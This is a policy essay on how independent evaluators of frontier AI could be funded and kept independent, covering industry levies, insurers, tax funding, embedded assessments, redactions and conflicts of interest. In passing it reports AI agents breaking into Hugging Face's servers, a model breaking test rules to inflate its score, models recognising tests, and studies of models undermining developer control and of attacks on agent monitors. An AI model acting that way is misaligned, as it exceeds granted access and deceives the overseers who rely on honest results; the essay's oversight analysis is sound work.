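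The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than to protect people. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would increase that risk by giving IVOs immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Immunity might attract more evaluators to a small field, but a careless evaluator would risk only its reputation.

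Fathom is an influential supporter of the market-based approach. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a January draft of the California bill, names Fathom as the bill's source. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a market in which licensed verifiers compete and companies opt in to get a trusted signal and legal clarity. Competition may well produce better tests, but it could also produce more lenient ones if developers choose among the verifiers, as may have happened with credit ratings.

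### Companies that stay out

The most serious objection to a voluntary fund is that only careful companies will join. Suppose verified status is worth $30 million to any developer through extra sales and legal protection, membership costs $10 million, and a damaging finding would cost $100 million. A careful developer has a 10% chance of receiving such a finding, and a careless developer has a 50% chance.

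| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Value of verified status | $30 million | $30 million |
| Membership fee | −$10 million | −$10 million |
| Expected cost of a damaging finding | −$10 million | −$50 million |
| **Gain or loss from joining** | **+$10 million** | **−$30 million** |
| Gain if non-members also lose $60 million in government sales | +$70 million | +$30 million |

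The careless developer has the strongest reason to avoid an examination, even though it needs one most. Lowering the membership fee makes little difference, because this developer would lose $20 million by joining even if membership were free.

Participation in existing evaluations has also been uneven. Brundage and colleagues reported in January that OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI had been less consistent. They knew of no outside testing of Chinese systems before release. Meta and xAI have since promised an audit under the White House accord, which Mistral and the Chinese developers have not signed.

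Supporters of voluntary schemes reply that staying out can become embarrassing. If nearly every developer had joined, customers might assume that the last one had something to hide. This pressure works only if customers notice and care. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* reports panellists' view that industry demand for independent assurance is still too weak, largely because few people know about it. Fathom has reason to want a larger market, so its report of weak demand deserves some weight.

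A better reply is to make staying out expensive. In the last row of the table, the careless developer joins because it would otherwise lose government customers. Brundage and colleagues recommend adding audit requirements to government purchasing, which could happen sooner than a general levy. Purchasing requirements would have less effect on developers that sell mainly to consumers or give their models away. Only a legal duty is likely to work for those developers, and even that may not reach a foreign developer with no American business.

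### The burden on small developers

Audits cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. A $2 million audit would cost a developer with $50 million in sales 4% of its revenue, but one with $500 million in sales 0.4%. Brundage and colleagues accept that some start-ups might abandon a product because they could not afford even a basic audit. Large developers might then support strict rules because the rules keep out competitors, a kind of benefit Stigler thought industries sought from regulation.

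Illinois avoids the problem by exempting small firms. Its law applies only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. However, revenue is a poor measure of danger. A new company might release a very capable model long before earning much from it, and Brundage and colleagues point out that a specialised system could be dangerous in one field while doing badly on general tests.

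A pooled fund can separate the decision to evaluate a company from the decision to charge it. The small developer in the example might pay nothing while the fund spends $2 million from larger companies on testing the developer's model. If the audited company has to pay, a regulator must choose between burdening the developer with the cost and leaving its model untested. Large developers may object to subsidising a rival's audit, but they benefit if it prevents an accident that would damage the whole industry.

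Kalkar and colleagues propose a fee that depends partly on how complex an assessment is, which could weaken this advantage. A small company with an unusual model could face a large bill despite the sliding scale. A developer whose fee rose with extra tests would also have a financial reason to oppose them. It would be simpler to charge by size alone and let the fund decide how much work each model needs.

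### Rivals and antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. Members of a common safety fund could use it to make such agreements, although paying into the fund is not one in itself. They might set a low price for evaluators' work, exchange release dates, or write standards that a new competitor could not meet.

An agreement to cooperate on safety can become an agreement that no company will move faster than the others. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint programme on pollution controls to delay introducing those controls. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing.

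Koivula and Tlaie think an independent nonprofit administrator would help with antitrust concerns. It could set evaluators' pay and keep developers from seeing each other's plans. It would be harder for the administrator to stay independent if the founding companies wrote the first rules, and the proposal gives industry a role in drawing up both the qualifications for evaluators and the approved methods.

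A compulsory levy largely avoids the question, because companies that pay a charge set by law have not made an agreement with each other. Regulators would still need to stop them from coordinating in meetings about the levy.

### Capture of the fund itself

A pooled fund frees evaluators from any one developer but may make them dependent on the fund. An evaluator that gets all its income from the fund has far more to lose by upsetting the fund's managers than by upsetting a client that supplies 17%. Anyone who captured the fund would also gain influence over many evaluators, whereas when developers pay their own evaluators, each developer can usually put pressure only on the ones it hires.

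Kalkar and colleagues try to prevent this by spreading authority among several bodies. Companies could not take part in governing the fund or vote on its awards, and independent accountants would audit its books every year. Companies could still give technical advice when the fund invited bids. The fund should publish this advice and its reasons for accepting or rejecting it, as it should with suggested research topics.

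The arrangement also puts the fund administrator under the body that decides who may call itself an IVO. An evaluator that fell out with the leadership might lose both its work and its approval. Separate governors reduce this risk, and a separate appeals body that could restore an evaluator's status would reduce it further.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, has published a stricter proposal. Only money from outside the industry would pay for the standards that define a safe or properly tested system, while developers would pay for testing equipment that every evaluator could use. This would keep industry money out of the most important decisions, but standards writers might then depend on a few donors or on politicians. Shared equipment can also influence results if its builders decide what it can measure.

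Kalkar and colleagues also want companies that use AI to contribute as the system expands to cover them. The fund could eventually have thousands of payers, as the American audit oversight board does, instead of six. But evaluators would have many more systems to examine, so lawmakers might need to reserve part of the budget for frontier models.

Evaluators outside the fund provide another check. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for researchers who test AI systems in good faith. With that protection, a university team or a charity could examine a model that the fund had passed too easily. A levy would therefore work better alongside some independent donations than if it replaced them entirely.

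### Payment by insurers

In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several others. More than 20 business owners responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers. Because the association had to pay for explosions, it had a good reason to inspect strictly. It grew into TÜV, now a large group of safety inspection companies, and Koivula and Tlaie use it as a model for AI.

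Whether this works for AI depends on the size of the loss. Suppose an insurer covers up to $100 million of a developer's losses, and a $2 million evaluation would lead to safety improvements.

| | Ordinary failure | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | $100 million | $50 billion |
| Yearly chance before the evaluation | 5% | 0.1% |
| Yearly chance after the evaluation | 2% | 0.05% |
| Expected saving for everyone | $3 million | $25 million |
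| Expected saving for the insurer | $3 million | $50,000 |

The insurer would pay to reduce ordinary failures but not catastrophes, although preventing catastrophes is worth more than eight times as much to society. Koivula and Tlaie recognise that AI risks may be too global and interconnected for insurers to treat like car accidents. They call for clear liability laws, which would make more losses insurable.

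If insurers paid for evaluations, they would choose the evaluators, but developers would still choose the insurers. A developer might prefer an insurer with undemanding tests, especially if it wanted the policy mainly to satisfy customers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments buy only from developers that have explicit cover for AI risks. This rule would need to be accompanied by a minimum standard for the tests behind each policy.

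Insurers therefore seem better suited to supplementing a levy than replacing it. They could pay for evaluations of risks like faulty products and data leaks, where they would soon learn from claims whether the evaluations were any good. A public or pooled fund could concentrate on the catastrophic risks that insurers leave out.

### Payment from general taxation

Governments could also pay evaluators from ordinary taxes. A $200 million programme would cost each American about 60 cents a year. Britain already does this with its AI Security Institute, which has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to Brundage and colleagues. METR, by comparison, has between 21 and 50 employees.

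Tax funding has practical advantages over a levy. Officials would not have to define "frontier developer" or defend a fee formula in court, and the budget would not shrink if a large company stopped developing AI. Developers also could not claim that their payments entitled them to faster or gentler treatment.

Kalkar and colleagues object that the companies creating the risk should bear the cost, because they profit from the technology and know the most about its dangers. This is a good argument about fairness but a weaker one about incentives, since a charge based on revenue costs a careful developer as much as a careless one of the same size. A government could also recover the cost by raising the companies' general taxes, without tying the evaluators' budget to the proceeds.

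Which government department houses an evaluator may matter more than where its money comes from. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded laboratory attached to the Commerce Department. A private organisation would run it under a long-term partnership with the government, which would make it easier to recruit experts and give them some independence. But the laboratory would also support export promotion and advance America's commercial leadership in AI. Its staff might find it awkward to report that a leading American model was unsafe while the department was promoting it abroad.

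However, a tax-funded evaluator would have to compete for money every year, as tobacco control does, and a levy earmarked for evaluation would protect it somewhat better. Lawmakers could combine the two, using taxes to fund standards and a core public institute and a levy to fund the evaluations themselves. Developers would then pay most of the cost, while taxes would pay the people who decide what counts as safe.

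## Pressures on AI evaluators that a levy does not remove

An evaluator funded entirely by a levy could still depend on developers for models, records and staff to interview. The levy would not stop evaluators from hoping for jobs at the companies they examine, or make their work easier to check. METR takes no payment for its assessments, and Transluce is taking none for its current work at OpenAI, so their recent agreements with developers are good evidence of which pressures would remain.

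### Access on the developer's terms

Until 2026, most evaluators tested nearly finished models over the internet, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before customers get it, much of the risk depends on how the company monitors and restrains its models, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, so it can examine earlier versions of a model and the model's safeguards.

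*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two early attempts at embedded assessment. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers. The investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

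In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators access like an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of these agreements, which the table compares with METR's latest work at Anthropic.

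| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11 weeks, to 29 October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks, from early December 2026 |
| Subject | How much AI is speeding up the company's research | Whether models try to undermine the company's control of them | The quality of the company's own alignment tests |
| What the company may remove | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
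| What the evaluator may say about it | That the company removed material, and whether findings depended on it | How the removals affect its conclusions | Whether the limits affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

METR's new agreement with OpenAI gives it more freedom to choose what it investigates. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR may set its own priorities within the agreed access.

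The agreements still fall short of the September promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

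A levy could help by paying for larger teams. METR's team at Anthropic was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, so it put in roughly 28 person-weeks of work, while Apollo's team of six could put in about 100 person-weeks. But even with more funding, OpenAI would still have to approve each Transluce employee who works on its premises, and it would still decide whether Transluce sees anything beyond what they first agreed.

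A levy could also replace free computing power. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats a research grant as under the evaluator's control, because the donor cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period, but a provider's credits as only partly so. Among the 12 African evaluation projects it studied, teams that designed their own tests but relied on others' infrastructure were never rated more than partly independent. The sample is small and the ratings depend on the researchers' judgement, but the distinction between grants and credits is useful. An evaluator with levy money could buy computing power from anyone, but it could get access to a closed model only from the company that made it.

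Evaluators can test some models without the developer's permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models done without the companies' involvement. These Chinese developers let anyone download their models, so they cannot punish an evaluator by withholding the next one. They can still withhold their training records and information about their internal practices.

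#### A legal right of entry

Nuclear regulation gives inspectors stronger access. The American Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at power plants, and its rules entitle them to immediate access equivalent to that of regular plant employees. Plant staff may not tell one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. OpenAI's assessors have a chief executive's promise in similar terms, but no law backs it.

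Charnock and colleagues also point to on-site inspection in banking, meat production and drug manufacturing. They want AI evaluators to see whatever an employee doing the same job would see, and developers to give a specific reason for any refusal. Because an evaluator inside an AI company may come across valuable secrets by accident, they suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work and limiting what they can take off the premises.

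These precautions seem reasonable, as long as the company does not use them to steer an evaluator away from a problem. For disputes over access, a levy law could include the binding arbitration that Kalkar and colleagues propose.

### Evidence that evaluators cannot publish

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under an ordinary non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and said it had not changed any conclusion at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

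By the autumn, METR had better terms. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

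Anthropic's reason is plausible, because the assessment was about how the company speeds up its research. But readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points, and another evaluator cannot check its reasoning from the published report. A table in the report lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. They would not know this if the contract had kept the removals secret too.

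METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR could compare the two versions only because it had access to both.

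Two restrictions in the OpenAI agreements could hide more. Transluce may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about it. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it in conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If the logs do not show this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo cannot report what the engineer said, but it can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

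This rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it gives the company a veto over the testimony that is hardest to get any other way. A narrower rule would let the company correct such testimony in the report but not stop the evaluator from publishing it.

Someone with no stake in the company should also see the full evidence. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company but belongs to the same organisation. An AI fund could have a second team check redacted evidence in confidence, as the Health Effects Institute did with the Six Cities data. In serious cases, Charnock and colleagues would also let evaluators take unresolved concerns to a government body.

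A developer could publish an unfavourable report in full and still release the model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if developers give the findings little weight in their decisions.

### Dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to speak frankly. On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the researchers published an open letter a week later denying they had mishandled sensitive information.

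*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why they were fired. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and he believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety before its short-term interests.

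OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information they had shared.

Outsiders cannot tell from the public record who is right. Even if Korbak's job included talking to METR, he could have told it something OpenAI had not cleared. Either way, engineers who aren't sure what they are allowed to share may now say less to evaluators, and the letter warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI's list of approved employees could reassure those on it but discourage everyone else.

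Employees of American nuclear plants have firmer protection, because federal law forbids an operator from punishing them for taking a safety concern to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and they do not need the operator's approval first. A levy law could give AI companies' employees similar protection when they talk to approved evaluators. It would need to bind the evaluators to confidentiality, because a company has good reason to worry about its trade secrets reaching a private organisation that also works with its rivals.

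### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation and research organisations, has written a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1. It covers an evaluator's access, resources, methods and freedom to present its results. The company being evaluated must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and the evaluator must disclose possible conflicts of interest. Readers can use a checklist to compare a particular evaluation with the standard. Transluce, METR and SecureBio, which works on biological risks, were early users.

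The forum applied similar ideas to embedded evaluators in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on 18 September. It set out five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent of the companies, control their own reports and disclose conflicts. They have no other significant business with the companies, and their pay does not depend on what they find.
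2. Companies embed several organisations with different expertise and viewpoints.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms. Companies have limited time to request redactions, and only to protect important interests such as security and privacy.
4. Companies cannot retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators can be confident that their funding will continue.
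5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

A levy would help most with the fourth condition, because a company could not cut an evaluator's budget after a bad report. It would help little with the third and fifth. OpenAI's November agreements partly meet the second condition because they involve four organisations, but OpenAI says these first assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. The announced topics do not include other important risks, such as harm to children who use chatbots.

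More than 100 people signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Joy Buolamwini, known for her work on bias in facial recognition. Several signatories run organisations that could gain work from the arrangement they recommend. The signatories call for such conditions to be written into rules and enforced, and say that far more work is needed.

### Jobs, shares and family ties

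Joe Bak-Coleman has published the most detailed criticism of AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he objects that AEF-1's employment question covers only staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. It misses someone who left such a company a month earlier or has a job offer from one. *PNAS*, a leading scientific journal, by contrast asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years.

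In METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. METR correctly answered "No" to a checklist question about working for the company at the same time, so a reader who saw only the checklist would not have learned of the talks. Bak-Coleman knew about them because METR had disclosed them elsewhere in its report.

The episode is evidence for both sides. METR was more open than AEF-1 required, and its findings were not flattering to Anthropic. An earlier review by METR (2026) had also found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. But disclosure leaves the evaluator's incentive in place, and nobody can tell whether the report would have been harsher without the job talks. The test in METR's own policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have materially less trust in the assessment,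 and many people would probably say yes.

Other professions have rules that go beyond disclosure. American federal employees generally may not work on a matter that affects a company with which they are negotiating a job. A senior bank examiner who oversaw a bank for at least two months in their final year of service cannot work for that bank for a year after leaving. An AI fund could adopt both rules, but the first would be hard on small teams, since a team of three loses a third of its staff when one member has to step aside.

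Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods both before an evaluator joins a company they have evaluated and before a former employee evaluates the company. Charnock and colleagues mention waiting periods as a way to protect the developer's trade secrets. A ban on joining a competitor would do that, but it would not protect independence if the evaluator could still join the company under examination.

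Higher pay for evaluators' staff would make developers' job offers less tempting. Raising the salaries of 50 specialists by $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year, an eighth of the $200 million levy in the earlier example. Even then, a nonprofit evaluator could not offer shares in a fast-growing company.

#### Financial interests

An evaluator who owns shares in the developer being evaluated would lose money if a damaging report lowered their price. Apollo Research excludes anyone in this position, while AEF-1 relies on disclosure, which also covers shares held by a spouse. Under the stricter rule for financial auditors, people working on an audit, and their spouses and dependants, may not own any shares in the client. AI evaluators could easily adopt this rule, although those who used to work for developers may hold shares that they cannot sell quickly.

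Bak-Coleman also points to ownership by competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI on that basis alone. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

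When two American heart associations write treatment guidelines, a panel member with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations it affects. An AI fund could likewise let Goodfire explain what it found inside a model while leaving the overall safety judgement to someone else. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's work, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work, so it may be better not to count it as independent evaluation at all.

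#### Friends and relatives

Family and social ties are harder to regulate. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who founded an AI company with his sister, gave her his shares when he left, and now runs an evaluation body that their father's charity funds. No specific question in AEF-1's checklist would reveal these connections. Disclosure rules can cover siblings and business partners, but requiring evaluators to list every friend and former housemate would be intrusive and probably useless.

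METR may soon have to apply its policy to a real case. Paul Christiano, the spouse of one METR investigator, is now on the board of OpenAI's foundation. If that investigator took part in new assessments of OpenAI, METR could no longer argue that the work came before the appointment. Excluding one person from one project easily solves that problem. Rotating evaluators, as audit firms do with lead partners, can limit the friendships that develop when an evaluator works beside the same people for months.

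### Donors with stakes in AI companies

In his first post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) described how wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities, which pay for evaluators that call themselves independent. Staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how the public would react if the companies were BP and Shell and their investors' charities paid for the environmental inspectors.

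Suppose a donor owns AI shares worth $1 billion and gives $10 million a year to an evaluator. A report that lowered the share price by 2% would cost the donor $20 million, twice the annual gift. The evaluator could notice this without the donor complaining. But one report will rarely move a share price that much. Many donors also fund this work because they are worried about AI, so they may welcome bad news about a model.

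Some donors have transferred their stakes to charitable bodies, as Bak-Coleman expects his critics to point out, and can no longer profit from them personally. But if the charity keeps the shares, the size of its future grants, which may include the evaluator's, will still depend on the share price.

A levy would remove most of this pressure from evaluators that gave up donations. But donations also pay for evaluators who can check the levy fund's work, so ending them would be unwise. AEF-1 could instead require evaluators to publish their main donors' holdings in AI companies, which Bak-Coleman says it does not currently do. The people who run the fund should have to disclose their holdings too.

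### A shared outlook

The charge that evaluators share one philanthropic and intellectual circle is about more than money. Bak-Coleman traces many members of the AI Evaluator Forum to funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good and has given heavily to research on catastrophic risks from AI. One chief executive in the forum previously advised OpenAI and directed the AI programme at a charity linked to the movement. A METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce. People also move from the charities to the developers, as the online post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* records.

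Research on how to evaluate AI comes from an equally small group. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* has eight authors, four of whom had also worked on Brundage's *Frontier AI Auditing*. Agreement between the two papers is therefore weaker support for a proposal than agreement between unconnected teams would be.

A shared outlook could make evaluators stricter in some ways and more lenient in others. People who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe might be harsher than average about that risk, but they may also overlook other risks or trust a developer whose leaders use the same vocabulary. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

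Bak-Coleman calls claims that AI is about to destroy humanity "crank claims", so part of his disagreement is with the subject that many evaluators have chosen. The connections he cites don't prove that any particular finding was wrong, but they are a reason someone outside the circle might hesitate to rely on it. He argues that the purpose of independence is public trust.

The evaluators replied to his first post by sending him AEF-1, which deals with particular conflicts and not with a whole field's outlook. A stronger answer is that expertise is scarce, so a rule against past ties to developers or to the movement's charities would leave few people able to do the work. The people connected with evaluation also don't all come from the same circle. The forum's members include the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the forum's letter attracted signatories with very different concerns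 about AI.

Scarcity is a good reason to accept these evaluators now, but not to leave the field as it is. A levy could pay to train people from other backgrounds, such as medicine, banking supervision and consumer protection. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations form consortia when none has all the necessary expertise. Such consortia would also bring different assumptions into the same evaluation.

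Newcomers would need some control over the work. Adan and colleagues describe a 2025 international testing exercise in which Kenyan researchers created new tasks on fraud and translated test data, while Singapore and Britain led the exercise and its main analysis. There is no record of Kenya running the models. An AI fund could easily repeat this pattern if it invited outsiders to contribute questions but let the same few organisations choose the methods and interpret the results.

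### Short tests and unsettled methods

Rules on access and conflicts of interest matter more when an evaluator's results are hard to check. Back-checks exposed false pollution readings in Gujarat because two honest engineers should get roughly the same number. They may be less effective at exposing false AI evaluations, since two honest evaluators could get substantially different results.

Evaluators can face time pressure, as in drug reviews that end just before a deadline, and paying them from a levy would not lengthen the test. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported in 2025 that METR had less time with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models than with an earlier one. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. If an evaluator finds nothing in a short test, its report can be the same whether the model is safe, the evaluator ran out of time to find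 the problem, or it didn't try very hard.

Longer tests have their own problem because the model keeps changing. A second team starting a month later may be testing a different system, in which case differences between the two teams' reports would prove little. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every three months.

Evaluators have more room to be lenient when their methods are unsettled. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out assumptions that AI evaluations rely on, many of which evaluators could not then justify well. These include that the evaluator has thought of all the important threats, that the test tasks are a good substitute for the real danger, and that the evaluator has drawn out everything the model can do. An evaluator could be lenient on any of these without writing anything false, by leaving out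 a threat, picking an easier task or ending the tests early.

METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on one choice. METR was estimating the length of software task that the model could complete half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model often broke the rules of the test to get a better score.

| How METR treated attempts to cheat | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
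|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure reliably |

METR published all three results and said none was a robust measurement. An evaluator who wanted to please a developer could have published only the most convenient one and defended the choice honestly. The November assessment of Anthropic had a similar problem. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main benchmark estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate of progress, but other choices of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

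This variation makes back-checks much less powerful. Suppose a lenient evaluator understates a danger by 20%, and a second team repeats each evaluation. The number of repeats needed for an 80% chance of detecting the leniency, at the usual 5% level of statistical significance, is roughly:

repeats = (2.8 × spread ÷ bias)²

Here the spread is the standard deviation of the differences between two honest teams' results.

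| Spread between honest teams | Repeats needed to detect a 20% bias |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2 |
| 30% | 18 |
| 50% | 49 |

METR lists nine assessments for 2025. At that rate, a fund that repeated every one would need more than five years to reach 49 repeat assessments, and the models and the evaluator's staff would have changed by then.

Medical research offers a partial remedy. Before a clinical trial starts, researchers register it and name the main outcome, so they cannot quietly switch to a more favourable one. AI evaluators could register their tasks and scoring rules in the same way. When they have to change a rule because a model does something unexpected, they could publish the result under both versions, as METR did. They would also need to agree on what to report, since disclosure practices still vary among evaluators with different roles and interests, according to *What information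 should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department, ISED.

If the fund kept a full record of what the model did during a test, a second evaluator could also rescore that record, without knowing the first evaluator's scores, instead of repeating the whole test. This would reveal lenient scoring fairly quickly, and the developer would not have to preserve an old model. However, rescoring would miss any threat that the first evaluator never tested.
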